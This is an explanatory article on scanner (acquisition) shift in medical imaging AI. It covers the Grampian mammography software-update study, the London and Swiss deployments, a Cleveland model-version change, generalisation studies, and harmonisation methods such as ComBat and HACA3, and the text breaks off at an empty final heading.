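# Scanner shift in radiology AI and what it teaches about monitoring deployed models for silent drift

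## What is scanner shift, and why can it go unnoticed?

Scanner shift is a change in how hospitals produce medical images while the patients stay the same. Researchers usually call it acquisition shift. It can happen when a hospital buys a new X-ray machine, the manufacturer updates the software that sharpens the pictures, or an engineer raises the radiation dose. A radiologist may hardly notice the difference, but an AI model that scores each image may start to give higher or lower scores. Hospitals act on those scores, so they then send more or fewer people for further tests.

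Drift, the wider term, is a change over time in a deployed model's inputs, outputs or performance. Silent drift produces no error message, so people find it only if they measure for it. Many products face this risk. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorizes medical devices for sale, had listed 1,016 devices that use AI by March 2025. Much of the evidence on scanner shift comes from mammography (breast X-rays), where screening programmes examine large numbers of mostly healthy women in much the same way every few years.

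### From the detector to the decision

A mammogram passes through several stages before it reaches a model. X-rays cross the compressed breast and strike a detector. The machine then compensates for defective detector elements, evens out the brightness across the field and sometimes removes geometric distortion. The result is called the "for processing" image, and its range of brightness is far wider than the human eye can use. The manufacturer's software therefore compresses that range, adjusts the contrast and may sharpen the picture or suppress noise, producing the "for presentation" image that the radiologist looks at (Goldring, Cooke and colleagues, 2026, *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare*). This software is proprietary, different sites often run different versions at the same time, and some suppliers tune it to a particular clinic's preferences.

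AI products generally take the presentation image as their input too. Clinics rarely keep unprocessed images for long, so developers have few to train on, as Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026) note in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings That May Affect the Output*. The obstacle in the UK's National Health Service is the cost of storage, according to *Assessing the generalisation of artificial intelligence across mammography manufacturers*. The model therefore depends on a processing step that engineers designed for human viewers, and the company that sells the model often has no control over when that step changes.

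Each image file also carries a header that records details such as the machine's model, software version, exposure and processing settings. In principle, a hospital could spot a change there. Mackenzie and colleagues collected headers from 498 mammography systems across the UK, dating from January 2023 to February 2024, and found that this would be hard. The systems covered seven models, each with between two and seven versions of its workstation software in use. Five clinics with Fujifilm machines had five different processing settings. On Siemens machines, the dose setting ranged from 80% to 150% of the standard. Every manufacturer puts the processing settings in a different part of the header, and the entry is often a string of letters and numbers without a key. On some Hologic machines, it held 145 separate values. The audit used images of a test object and ran no AI on them, so it measures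 how much the equipment varies but not how much a model's output would change.

The model takes the pixels and returns a score, such as an estimate of how likely the mammogram is to show cancer. If the score is above a threshold, the hospital acts on it. In breast screening, it usually recalls the patient for further tests. Where AI has replaced one of the two people who read each mammogram, a score above the threshold may instead send the case to a panel that decides whether to recall the patient.

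### How decisions change while the ranking holds

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whose score is above the threshold. Specificity is the share of healthy people whose score is not. The recall rate is the share of all screened people whom the clinic calls back or a model would call back.

The fourth measure, the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the chance that the model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one. A model with no predictive ability has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUC of 1 (*Performance evaluation of predictive AI to support medical decisions*, 2024). The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't need a threshold as the other three measures do.

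An operating point is a threshold together with the sensitivity and specificity it produces. The right operating point depends on how the model is used. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, give the example of a tool that sorts urgent cases from routine ones, where sensitivity must be near-perfect but low specificity may be acceptable. A model that replaces a second human reader should have about the same balance of sensitivity and specificity as a human. Developers usually set the threshold using a set of test images and assume that later images will resemble them.

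In a hypothetical clinic, a model scores images from twelve women, and the clinic recalls anyone who scores above 0.30. Ten of the women are healthy and score 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.14, 0.17, 0.20, 0.23, 0.26 and 0.31. Two have cancer and score 0.45 and 0.60. The clinic therefore recalls both women with cancer and one healthy woman. A software update then makes every image slightly sharper, which adds 0.08 to every score. The three highest-scoring healthy women now score 0.31, 0.34 and 0.39, and the clinic recalls all three. If the update instead cut every score by 40%, the two women with cancer would score 0.27 and 0.36, and the first would get a clear result.

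| | Original scores | Every score plus 0.08 | Every score cut by 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy women recalled | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Women with cancer recalled | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Sensitivity | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Specificity | 90% | 70% | 100% |
| Recall rate | 25% | 42% | 8% |
| AUC | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The AUC stays at 1.0 throughout because, in all twenty possible pairs of a woman with cancer and a healthy woman, the one with cancer has the higher score. A shift that keeps the scores in the same order does not affect the AUC. But the order can change if the shift is not the same for every image. If a clinic updates one of its two machines and the update adds 0.15 to the scores, a healthy woman scanned on the updated machine could score 0.46, above a woman with cancer who scored 0.45 on the other machine, and the AUC for the whole clinic would fall.

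Real scores overlap more than these do, but the same pattern occurs in practice. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Google mammography model that ran at 12 London screening sites in the winter of 2023–24 without influencing anyone's care. The team had set the model's thresholds on data from around 2016. The AUC was 0.98 on both the older images and the new ones. Yet the model would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. After the team adjusted the thresholds, the model's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. Newer machines were only part of the cause, since the human readers had also changed their habits and the mix of cases differed. The study therefore shows that a threshold can stop fitting while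 the ranking holds, but it doesn't isolate the scanner as the reason.

### What else can change besides the scanner

A jump in the recall rate does not by itself implicate the equipment. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, sorted the possible causes with three letters. Z is the patient's real anatomy, X is the image, and Y is the label, meaning the correct answer for the case, such as a biopsy result. Acquisition shift is a change in P(X|Z), the images that a given anatomy produces. Population shift is a change in P(Z), the patients themselves: their ages, say, or their diets. Prevalence shift is a change in P(Y), how common the disease is. Annotation shift is a change in P(Y|X), so that the same image now gets a different label, perhaps because a clinic has adopted another grading scale or has given the labelling to trainees. (There is a fifth type,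 in which the disease itself takes a different form in the body.)

Several kinds of shift can occur together. Castro and colleagues imagine a model for outlining brain tumours that is trained on high-resolution MRI scans of mostly older patients. When hospitals then use it with ordinary scanners on people of all ages, both the images and the anatomy differ from the training data.

The distinctions matter because the same symptom can call for opposite responses. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 90%, and a clinic screens 1,000 women. If 10 of them have cancer, the model flags those 10 and 99 healthy women, a recall rate of 10.9%. If 50 have cancer, it flags those 50 and 95 healthy women, a rate of 14.5%. The rate is a third higher even though nothing is wrong with the model. Sensitivity is measured only in people with the disease and specificity only in people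 without it, so changing the ratio between the two groups changes neither measure, as *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024) points out.

With annotation shift, by contrast, the images and scores can stay exactly the same while more of the decisions based on them become wrong, because doctors have changed what counts as correct. No statistic computed only on images or scores could detect this.

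Other writers group these changes differently. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) sets out the view of a working group hosted by the UK medicines regulator. The group uses the statistical term "covariate drift" for any change in a model's inputs, whether new patients or a new scanner caused it. The two causes can look alike to someone who watches only the incoming images. But some of the extra recalls may be justified if the patients are older than before, and none are if the scanner is only producing a sharper picture of the same breast. Harmonization, which adjusts images or measurements from different scanners to make them comparable, is meant to correct for the scanner and could do harm if it erased a real difference between patients.

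### Differences between places and changes over time

Many studies compare hospitals or machines during a single period. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (2026), Blum, Morant and colleagues applied one commercial model to 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme that used three makes of machine. With the same threshold of 23 out of 100 for every make, the model flagged 23.5% of the mammograms from Siemens machines, 22.7% from GE and 5.0% from Philips. It failed to flag 12 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found on the Philips machines. Different women attended the different sites, but the average Philips score was still about ten points lower after adjustment for age, breast density and several other factors.

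The gap here came from a difference between machines, not from drift, so a careful local test before launch could have exposed it. That test could not detect drift that began afterward.

Guan and colleagues show that the same calculation can be used to check for a shift between two sites or over time. An analyst measures how far the new data lie from a reference set, a fixed body of earlier data or outputs, and reports a shift when the distance passes a chosen limit. One comparison may be enough between two sites, but monitoring over time requires the analyst to repeat it as images arrive and to choose how many recent images to include each time.

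Rotalinti and colleagues suggest, as a rough guide, that abrupt drift takes days or weeks and gradual drift takes five to ten years. An ageing population causes gradual drift, while a software update can cause abrupt drift. In a study of screening in Grampian, Scotland, an update to the mammography machines roughly tripled the share of women whom an unchanged AI product would have recalled.

Abrupt changes can also add up to a gradual one. Roschewitz and colleagues simulated a hospital that phases out one scanner while another takes over. Each image comes from one scanner or the other, but the hospital's overall balance between sensitivity and specificity shifts steadily during the transition. Such mixed equipment is normal. Mackenzie and colleagues found between two and six software versions in use at any one time among 26 Hologic machines that one British physics department tested between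 2011 and 2024.

### Why nobody gets a warning

The software keeps running after a scanner update because the scanner still delivers files with the right format and enough pixels, and the model returns a score for any such file. Products do reject some cases. For example, the Google system that Kelly and colleagues tested excludes images below a minimum size, cases with missing or extra views, women with breast implants, and cases that a human reader has already marked for repeat imaging. An image slightly sharper than last month's would pass all of these checks.

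Comparing a model's scores with the labels would help catch scanner shift, but in screening many labels come late. When a clinic recalls a woman, further tests can settle her case fairly soon. A woman with a clear result is harder to classify because screening may have missed a cancer. The UK screens women every three years, and Kelly and colleagues followed them for 39 months before counting a mammogram as normal. Doctors also take biopsies mainly where something already looks suspicious, so the labels that arrive early describe an unrepresentative group. Cancers are also rare. The London deployment covered 9,266 women and found 73 cancers, which leaves few cases for estimating sensitivity.

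Outcomes were not yet available, so the London team monitored the recall rate instead. It is quick to compute, but both the cohort and the rate varied considerably from week to week. A falling rate is also easy to misread. In the twelve-woman example, cutting every score by 40% lowers the recall rate from 25% to 8% and ends the false alarms, which a clinic might welcome. But the model also no longer flags one woman's cancer, which may not be found until she develops symptoms or returns for her next screen.

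### The parts of an agent

A general-purpose agent, a language model that uses tools to carry out tasks over many steps, has more parts that can change than a mammography model, which has a narrow job and one kind of input. The agent's model weights, the numbers produced by training, correspond most closely to the imaging model. Its instructions are text that the developer or customer supplies with each task to set out the agent's role and limits. Its tools are programs it can operate, such as a browser or a code editor, each with its own versions and faults. Its memory holds notes and records from earlier steps or sessions. The computing system that serves the agent runs the weights on particular hardware, with particular settings, and determines which version of the model handles a request. A change in any of these parts can alter what the agent does on the same task, and several companies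 may control them, so a customer can get different behaviour in June than in March under the same product name.

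## What went wrong when scanners, software or hospitals changed?

An imaging model has few enough parts that researchers can sometimes trace a change in its behaviour to one of them. The clearest case is the Grampian study, where the mammography machines changed but the model did not.

### A software update in Grampian

For this study, published in 2023, a team from the University of Aberdeen and NHS Grampian, the regional health service in north-east Scotland, ran a commercial AI product on the mammograms from one full three-year screening cycle, April 2016 to March 2019. After exclusions, 55,916 screens remained, and the service had found cancer in 450 of them. The study was retrospective, and because the women had already had their results, the model's output could not affect any patient.

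The product, Mia, comes from Kheiron Medical Technologies, a London company. It examines the four standard views in a screen and returns a score from 0 to 1. The preset threshold for recall was a score of 0.1117 or more. Kheiron had trained and tested Mia on images from four manufacturers' machines and calibrated it on several types of machine, including an older Hologic model, the Lorad Selenia. Grampian's five machines were all Hologic's Selenia Dimensions, a model on which nobody had evaluated Mia. The team knew of no differences between the five at the outset.

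On the Grampian images, Mia had an AUC of 0.95, so it ranked the women well, but at Kheiron's threshold it would have recalled 47.7% of them. The service had recalled 5.0%, and the UK standard for clinics where two people read each mammogram is below 9%. This first problem was a difference between places, like the gap between makes of machine in the Swiss screening programme.

The team then gave Kheiron a calibration set of 16,204 screens, not all of them from the 55,916, and Kheiron used it to calculate a threshold of 0.2938 for Grampian. The team plotted the monthly recall rate at this threshold and found a second problem. The rate jumped suddenly on four of the five machines, at dates that differed between machines.

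The team looked for the reason in the image headers. On all four machines, the jump coincided with an update of the machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8. The fifth machine, a mobile unit, stayed on 1.7 for the whole period, and nobody had updated Mia. The headers had recorded the new version number from the day of each update, but nobody checked them until recalls jumped.

| | Software 1.7 | Software 1.8 |
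|---|---|---|
| Mia's monthly recall rate at a threshold of 0.2938 | 8.3% to 13.2% | 23.8% to 38.6% |
| First human reader's monthly recall rate | 3.8% to 6.9% | 2.5% to 7.9% |
| First human reader's sensitivity | 85.4% | 87.9% |
| First human reader's specificity | 95.1% | 95.6% |
| Threshold that Kheiron set afterwards | 0.2712 | 0.4319 |

The human reader's range is wider after the update mainly because some of those months had few screens. The lowest figure, 2.5%, is 7 women out of 282, and the highest is 13 out of 164.

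The machines received the update on different dates, which makes other causes unlikely. A change in the women attending, or a rise in cancer, could explain the results only if it had reached each machine in the same month as its new software. Human readers were also looking at the same images, and their recall rate barely changed. Version 1.8 contained several enhancements that could change how an image looks, and the team did not separate their effects, so it is not known which part of the update mattered.

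Because the scores went up in this case, a clinic that had kept the threshold at 0.2938 would have called back two or three times as many women for tests. Most of them would have had nothing wrong with them, but the clinic would probably not have missed more cancers.

Kheiron's remedy was to set one threshold for each software version. Even this was awkward, because fewer than a fifth of the screens came after an update and they contained only 66 cancers found at screening. The team had to supply 35 extra cancer cases from one machine to make the second threshold less vulnerable to chance. (How much data a clinic needs is a question for the section on slow decline.)

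The team then tested the two new thresholds on the 45,444 of its 55,916 screens that Kheiron had not used for calibration. Mia would have recalled 13.0% of the women and found 277 of the 303 cancers, while the first human reader recalled 5.4% and found 261. Mia would also have recalled 47 of the 138 women who were diagnosed between screening rounds, after the service had given them a clear result. At the original threshold of 0.1117, Mia would have found 298 of the 303 cancers, 21 more than at the new thresholds, but with about 16,000 more recalls. The recall rate still varied between machines of the same model, from 11.9% to 15.5%, although the team treats that comparison as exploratory.

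Two of the study's authors worked for Kheiron. The company could not see the outcomes while it produced the scores, and university data scientists did the evaluation in a workspace that Kheiron could not access. The larger limitation is that the study covers only one product, one model of machine and one region. Version 1.8 might not have affected another company's model at all, or a different update might have changed that model's scores but not Mia's.

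The team considered letting each clinic adjust its own threshold, but concluded that many clinics would struggle to gather enough data or would lack the expertise. It suggested a national framework with representative data instead.

### What happened when Grampian used the AI live

In 2023 the same service used Mia on the mammograms of women who were still waiting for their results. The evaluation, called GEMINI, ran from late February to early October. Two people read every mammogram as usual, without seeing Mia's output (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*). If they decided against a recall but Mia flagged the case for one, senior readers looked at it again with the suspicious regions marked.

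That happened for 1,345 of the 10,889 women. The senior readers recalled 55 of them, 11 of whom had cancer. Routine screening had already found cancer in 106 other women. The team also simulated a workflow in which Mia replaced the second reader whenever its result matched the first reader's finding that a woman was clear. Together with the extra reviews, this would have raised the number of cancers found by 10.4% and cut the reading work by up to 31%, with almost no change in the recall rate.

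Because of the earlier finding about software, the service paused all hardware and software changes to the mammography machines during the GEMINI evaluation. That was sensible, but it means the good results come from a period when the known cause of trouble could not occur. A screening service could hardly avoid such changes for as long as it used an AI product.

The pause also began too late to keep the images the same. By 2023 the machines ran software version 1.10, which is later than either version in the first study. Kheiron recommended recalibrating Mia before the start, but time and governance constraints prevented this, so the team used thresholds derived from the old images. Mia's recall rate was 14.6%, compared with 13.0% in the retrospective study. De Vries and colleagues suggest that natural variation or the newer machine software could explain the difference. Mia had also changed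 from version 2.0.1 to version 3, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the machine software.

The difference of 1.6 percentage points is small compared with the earlier tripling. Still, the people who had discovered the problem had to start without the fix, even though the maker was offering it. A hospital with less experience and a fixed launch date seems unlikely to do better.

The UK National Screening Committee does not recommend AI for the NHS breast screening programme because it judged the evidence insufficient in quality and quantity. According to the University of Glasgow's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* (2026), the next step is a trial called EDITH at sites throughout the UK. The more sites a trial includes, the harder it will be to keep every machine's software unchanged.

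### Google's model on a newer machine

Before Google's mammography model ran in London, Kelly and colleagues tested it on 115,973 older screening exams, mostly from 2015 and 2016, at five screening services. The results were similar on machines from Hologic, GE and Siemens, but they differed between two Hologic models. The AI would have recalled 10.9% of the 4,692 women screened on the newer Selenia Dimensions and 6.3% of the 77,840 screened on the older Lorad Selenia.

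Mia's preset threshold had failed on the Dimensions in Grampian. So two models from different companies recalled unexpectedly many women on the same equipment, which makes a problem specific to one product less likely. But the Google figures are raw rates for two different groups of women, and differences between the groups may explain some of the gap. The paper's discussion describes the gap as a doubling, but the higher rate is 1.7 times the lower one.

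The team running the London deployment expected to adjust the threshold and planned for it. They wanted a recall rate no more than two percentage points above the first human reader's. They also wanted the predicted number of cases going to arbitration, where a panel settles disagreements, to stay below 2.5 times the usual number. After about two weeks of silent running at the 12 sites, the model's recall rate was two to three times the readers', so the team reset the thresholds using the new data.

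Resetting the threshold worked at one of the two screening services, where the model's rate ended two percentage points above the readers'. At the other, it was still 5.3 points above, more than twice the gap the team had aimed for. The team could tell from two weeks of data that the old threshold was wrong, but they evidently needed more to find the right one for both services.

Kelly and colleagues list the newer Hologic machine as one of several changes in the eight years between the images used to set the thresholds and the deployment. The human readers had also become more specific, especially at the second service. The team measured the model against these readers, so if they recall fewer healthy women, the model's excess grows even if its scores stay the same. Cancer was also more common after the reset. In Grampian the researchers had a date for each software update and could look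 for a jump at that point. The London team had no such dates, and nobody can say how much of the excess came from the machines.

The deployment lasted only about eight weeks at each service, so it also doesn't show how long a corrected threshold would keep working. The authors expect that clinics can handle moderate drift by moving the threshold, but that a substantial change in how images are produced may require retraining the model.

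### A new version of the model

At University Hospitals Cleveland Medical Center in Ohio, the model changed while the images stayed the same. The hospital uses an AI tool to measure calcium in the arteries of the heart, a sign of heart disease, on CT scans taken for lung cancer screening. The tool's maker replaced version 1.3 with version 1.4 throughout the hospital system under a predetermined change control plan, by which the FDA authorizes certain changes in advance. The maker advertised better diagnostic performance and better detection of stents, the small tubes that hold an artery open.

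The radiologists noticed a shift in the scores and ran both versions on scans from 110 patients. Carey reported the results from the 2025 meeting of the Radiological Society of North America in *Opportunistic screening leads to AI performance discovery*. Version 1.4 detected eight of the ten known stents, and version 1.3 detected none. But in patients without stents, the average calcium score fell 36%, from 452.7 with version 1.3 to 288.5 with version 1.4. Eighteen patients moved from moderate to minimal risk, and one moved from severe to minimal.

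Both versions processed the same scans, so neither the scanner nor the patients can explain the drop, but the comparison does not settle which version is right. The main evidence for version 1.3 is that the radiologists preferred it in most cases, a subjective judgement. If they were right, this error is more dangerous than the one in Grampian, because a falsely low score can reassure a patient who has heart disease.

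The stent improvement the maker advertised was real, so a hospital that checked only that would have been satisfied. The Cleveland group has stopped relying on the updated software, but going back to version 1.3 has not been automatic, and the hospital is still working with the maker on what to do.

### Images that never reached the model

A model can also stop giving scores because of a fault elsewhere in the hospital's computers. In Radiology Business' *What makes AI a friend, foe or time thief in radiology?*, Patricia Balthazar, medical director for quality and safety in radiology at Emory University, described a recent server change that altered the routing of images, so some AI tools could no longer analyse them. Balthazar did not say how many scans were affected or for how long.

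In GEMINI, a similar fault kept images from 4,992 women, 29.1% of those eligible, from reaching Mia. An old coding error ended the mammographer's computer session after 30 minutes of inactivity. Cancer detection and recall by the human readers were about the same in these women as in the others, so the missing images probably did not distort the results. The fault also did not put the women at risk, because two people read every mammogram anyway. But if Mia had replaced the second reader, someone would have had to notice the missing scores and find people to read those cases.

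This kind of fault should be the easiest to catch, because a clinic can compare the number of scans it has sent with the number of scores it has received. A check on the scores alone could miss it, because the scores that do come back are normal.

Balthazar also warned about ordinary changes in scanner settings, such as slice thickness. A CT scan is a stack of cross-sections, and hospitals can choose how thick to make them. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Soliman (2026) simulated changes in scanner settings on 21 public scans that contained 126 lung nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. A freely available model detected 45.2% of the nodules on the original scans, but only 26.2% with slices 5 mm thick. Detection changed little with 3 mm slices or with noise added to imitate lower radiation doses.

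The likely reason is that a thick slice averages a small nodule together with the lung around it, so the nodule fades into the background. Random noise makes the image grainier but doesn't change the nodule's shape or average brightness. This was a small simulation with a single model, which missed more than half the nodules even under the best conditions, but it suggests that a change can do harm in a different way from the Grampian update. The 5 mm slices had lost some of the information in the image, and the model found fewer nodules at every threshold Soliman tried between 0.1 and 0.9.

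### Earlier studies of new hospitals and new scanners

Researchers had warned well before these cases that models could perform worse at new hospitals. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained models on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and from both combined. They tested each model on new X-rays from both sources and from a hospital network in Indiana that had supplied no training images for pneumonia. The table gives the AUCs.

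| Training images | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

The NIH and Mount Sinai models each did worse at the other's hospital. Both also scored lower in Indiana than at their own hospitals, but those differences were not statistically significant. A model trained on data from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on a pooled test set from those hospitals, but only 0.815 in Indiana. Performance was significantly worse at an outside hospital in three of five comparisons.

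The model scored 0.931 on the pooled test set, but only 0.733 and 0.805 when Zech and colleagues tested it separately on the two hospitals it was trained on. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so many of the pairs compared in the pooled AUC consist of a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it. A model can rank these pairs correctly just by recognizing the hospital. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking all Mount Sinai patients above all NIH patients, without using the X-rays, would score 0.861.

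A network trained to recognize which hospital an X-ray came from correctly identified more than 99.9% of the images from each of the two hospitals. To test whether the pneumonia models relied on such hospital differences, the researchers built training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital and varied only how common pneumonia was. When it was equally common at both, the model did about as well in Indiana as on the pooled test. When it was ten times as common at one hospital, the pooled result improved but the Indiana result did not.

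So the fall from 0.931 to 0.815 came mostly from losing a shortcut. In Indiana the model ranked patients at least as well as it did within either of its home hospitals, although this estimate is rough because Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia. The study compared places and did not follow any of them over time. But a model that has learned to use traces of the equipment as a clue to disease could plausibly go wrong when its own hospital replaces that equipment.

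In the same year, a team from DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London published a system designed with new scanners in mind. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes how the system reads three-dimensional scans of the retina in two stages. The first network turns the scan into a map of 15 classes, covering tissues, signs of disease and image faults. The second uses only this map to recommend how urgently the patient should see a specialist. On 997 patients scanned with the hospital's main type of machine, the system's recommendations were wrong 5.5% of the time, about the same as the two best specialists.

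The researchers also trained a single network to go straight from scan to recommendation, and it had the same error rate of 5.5%. The two-stage design was easier to adapt to another machine because its second stage doesn't use the raw scan, so only the first needs retraining to recognize tissue on new equipment. De Fauw and colleagues tried this on 116 patients scanned with another manufacturer's machine, whose images looked very different. They report that referral accuracy held up after they retrained the first stage. That retraining required somebody to know that the scanner was different, so the design would help a hospital that plans to buy a new machine more than one whose machine changes without notice.

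### How typical are these cases?

A handful of incidents cannot show how often scanner shift happens. The nearest thing to a count comes from external validation studies, in which researchers test a model on data from somewhere other than where they developed it. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) covers 83 such studies of 86 algorithms. Of these algorithms, 70 performed at least slightly worse on the outside data. On a scale from 0 to 1, performance was lower by at least 0.05 for 42 algorithms and by at least 0.10 for 21.

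AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?* reports that performance changed little for 46.5% of the algorithms and improved by at least 0.05 for 4.6%. Just over half, 44 of 86, therefore avoided a drop of 0.05 or more. Yu and colleagues found no feature of the studies that predicted which algorithms would do badly.

An older review, *Radiology artificial intelligence*, covers 535 articles published from 2015 to 2019, 98% of them retrospective. Only 77 allowed a direct comparison between internal and external results. In those, performance was also lower on external data, by 6% on average, with a range from a 4% gain to a 44% loss.

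These reviews could easily understate the problem, because a developer whose product fails at another hospital has little incentive to publish the result. The index entry for the review by Yu and colleagues lists publication bias and small external datasets among the review's limitations. According to the entry, models that did better on outside data should also be viewed with caution, because some of the test images may have leaked into training or the outside data may have been unrepresentative.

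The choice of measure is a further reason. According to AuntMinnie, the comparison was between AUCs. Mia had an AUC of 0.95 in Grampian while its preset threshold would have recalled nearly half of all women, and a tally of AUCs would count that as a success. The reviews are therefore evidence of how well models rank patients in new places, but they may miss the failures a clinic would notice first.

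They also offer little evidence about change over time. Of the cases in this section, only the Grampian study follows the same machines through an update with a known date while the model stayed the same. The London deployment spans eight years but involves several causes at once, and the Cleveland comparison concerns a change in the model. The two most recent incidents in working hospitals became public through a conference talk and an interview. Others were probably reported only in support tickets, and some hospitals will not have noticed that anything happened.

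However, the tripling in Grampian may be an extreme case. Updates that change nothing rarely lead to a paper, and nobody has published a count of how many scanner updates left AI products unaffected. None of the accounts here reports harm to a patient. In the mammography studies, this is partly because the model was designed either to have no influence on care or only to prompt people to take another look.

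Some models continued to perform well. Google's model ranked women as well in the London deployment as on the old images, despite newer machines and an eight-year gap, and it performed consistently across three manufacturers. Mia ranked women well on a machine it had not been tested on. After Kheiron reset the thresholds, Mia's sensitivity in Grampian was at least as good as the first reader's. In these two products, the ability to tell suspicious mammograms from normal ones carried over to new conditions much better than the threshold did, and a clinic can change the threshold without retraining the model.

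## Can the images or the scores be corrected?

A threshold acts only after the model has scored the image. Earlier corrections can make the scanners more alike, alter the images or adjust measurements taken from them. Most of the evidence on these corrections comes from brain MRI, where researchers want to pool scans from many hospitals. It is therefore mostly about brain volumes and similar measurements, with less on the decisions of a diagnostic product.

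### Before the scan

Using the same settings at every hospital is the obvious first step, but it only partly standardizes MRI, because two machines with identical settings can still produce different images. The review *Harmonization in Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (Yang, Shomal-Zadeh and Gholipour, 2025) explains that each manufacturer has its own way of producing the radio pulses and magnetic fields behind a scan, and operators can't see or change most of the details. Open-source tools now let researchers write the pulse sequence once and run it on scanners from several manufacturers. In one comparison cited in the review, this cut the disagreement between two scanners in a measure of water diffusion in the brain by 35–50%. But the approach depends on the manufacturers' cooperation, and nobody has tested it on a large scale. Mammography clinics have even less control over how their machines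 process images, and freezing updates, as in the GEMINI evaluation, is about as much as a clinic can standardize by itself.

A phantom is a test object of known composition. If a technician scans the same phantom on two machines, any difference in the images must come from the machines. Phantoms are good for detecting changes in a machine, but they are a poor guide to what a patient's measurement should have been.

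*A Guide to ComBat Harmonization of Imaging Biomarkers in Multicenter Studies* (Orlhac, Eertink and colleagues, 2022) shows why, using PET scans, which measure how much of a radioactive tracer a tissue takes up, from patients at two hospitals. Converting a reading from the second hospital to the first hospital's scale means multiplying by 1.05 and adding 0.07 for liver, but multiplying by 1.13 and adding 1.84 for a breast tumour. A reading of 5 becomes 5.3 in the liver and 7.5 in a tumour. The blurrier scanner mixes a small tumour's signal with that of its surroundings, but blurring has little effect on readings from an organ as large as the liver. A phantom would give the right conversion only for tissue it resembled.

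Human volunteers who travel from scanner to scanner avoid much of this problem. One healthy man has had his brain scanned on 116 MRI machines. In *Harmonizing MR Images Across 100+ Scanners*, Hays, Zuo and colleagues (2026) ran the same measuring software on all 116 scans. Although the brain was the same each time, the standard deviation of the volumes was 3.9% to 9.0% of the average, depending on the brain region. Such data are expensive, and the volunteers are usually healthy, so the scans reveal little about how disease looks on each machine. A similar dataset is unlikely for mammography, since every extra image would expose a healthy woman to X-rays.

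### Redrawing the images

The simplest corrections to an image change only its brightness. One method subtracts the average brightness and divides by the standard deviation. Another, histogram matching, adjusts the brightness scale until the image has the same spread of dark and light as a reference image. Yang and colleagues warn that bright lesions can distort the result. A third method, White Stripe, uses healthy-looking white matter as its reference, and it can fail in patients whose disease affects the white matter. All of these methods assume that something in the image is stable, and disease can make that assumption false.

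Generative models can redraw an image as if another scanner had taken it. CycleGAN, an early example, trains one network to translate from scanner A's style to scanner B's and a second to translate back. Training penalizes any difference between the original image and the one translated there and back, so it doesn't need scans of the same person from both machines. It also rewards output that looks typical of scanner B's training images, so the network can remove a lesion if few of those images contain lesions, or add one if many do. Yang and colleagues note that existing measures of image quality have difficulty detecting such changes.

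HACA3, a more recent method, is designed to separate anatomy from style. One network encodes the patient's anatomy, a second encodes the contrast typical of the scanner and its settings, and a third encodes the image quality. A decoder then combines the patient's anatomy with the contrast of a chosen target image. Hays and colleagues trained an extended version on scans of 996 people from 132 scanners. For the man with 116 scans, it reduced the variation in measured volume to between 1.5% and 2.9%.

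That is a large improvement, but low variation doesn't prove that an image is faithful. A network that produced the same average brain for everyone would have no variation. The extended version also leaves a region blank if none of the patient's scans cover it, which lowers the risk of invented anatomy but doesn't protect a small lesion in a region that the scans do cover. Hays and colleagues validated the method mainly on healthy people and people with multiple sclerosis, and say its performance in other groups is untested.

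### ComBat: adjusting the measurements

ComBat leaves the image alone and adjusts numbers taken from it, such as the volume of a brain region. It came from genetics, where it corrected for differences between laboratory batches. The model is

y = a + Xb + g + d·e

Here y is the measurement and a is the overall average. X holds the patient's characteristics, such as age or stage of disease, and b is their effect. The scanner adds a shift, g, and multiplies the remaining variation by a scale, d. What is left, e, is the patient's own deviation from the value one would expect. ComBat estimates a, b, g and d from many patients and then removes the scanner's part:

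corrected value = (y − a − Xb − g)/d + a + Xb

Orlhac and colleagues illustrate the method with simulated tumour measurements from two sites. At site A, the measurements average 8 for patients with limited disease and 10 for those with advanced disease, with a standard deviation of 3 in both groups. At site B, the averages are 12 and 14 and the standard deviation is 4. With site A as the reference, a is 8, b is 2 for advanced disease, and site B has a shift of 4 and a scale of 4/3.

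Suppose a patient with advanced disease measures 18 at site B. Subtracting 8, 2 and 4 leaves 4, and dividing by 4/3 gives 3. Adding back 8 and 2 gives a corrected value of 13. This is one standard deviation above site A's average for advanced disease, just as 18 was at site B.

ComBat is fast and needs no images, which helps to explain its popularity. Orlhac and colleagues found at least 51 papers that had used it on measurements from MRI, CT or PET scans since 2017. Performance was better with ComBat in 41% of them, and 18% reported no benefit. The other 41% gave only the corrected results, so a reader can't tell whether the correction helped.

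### Recent comparisons

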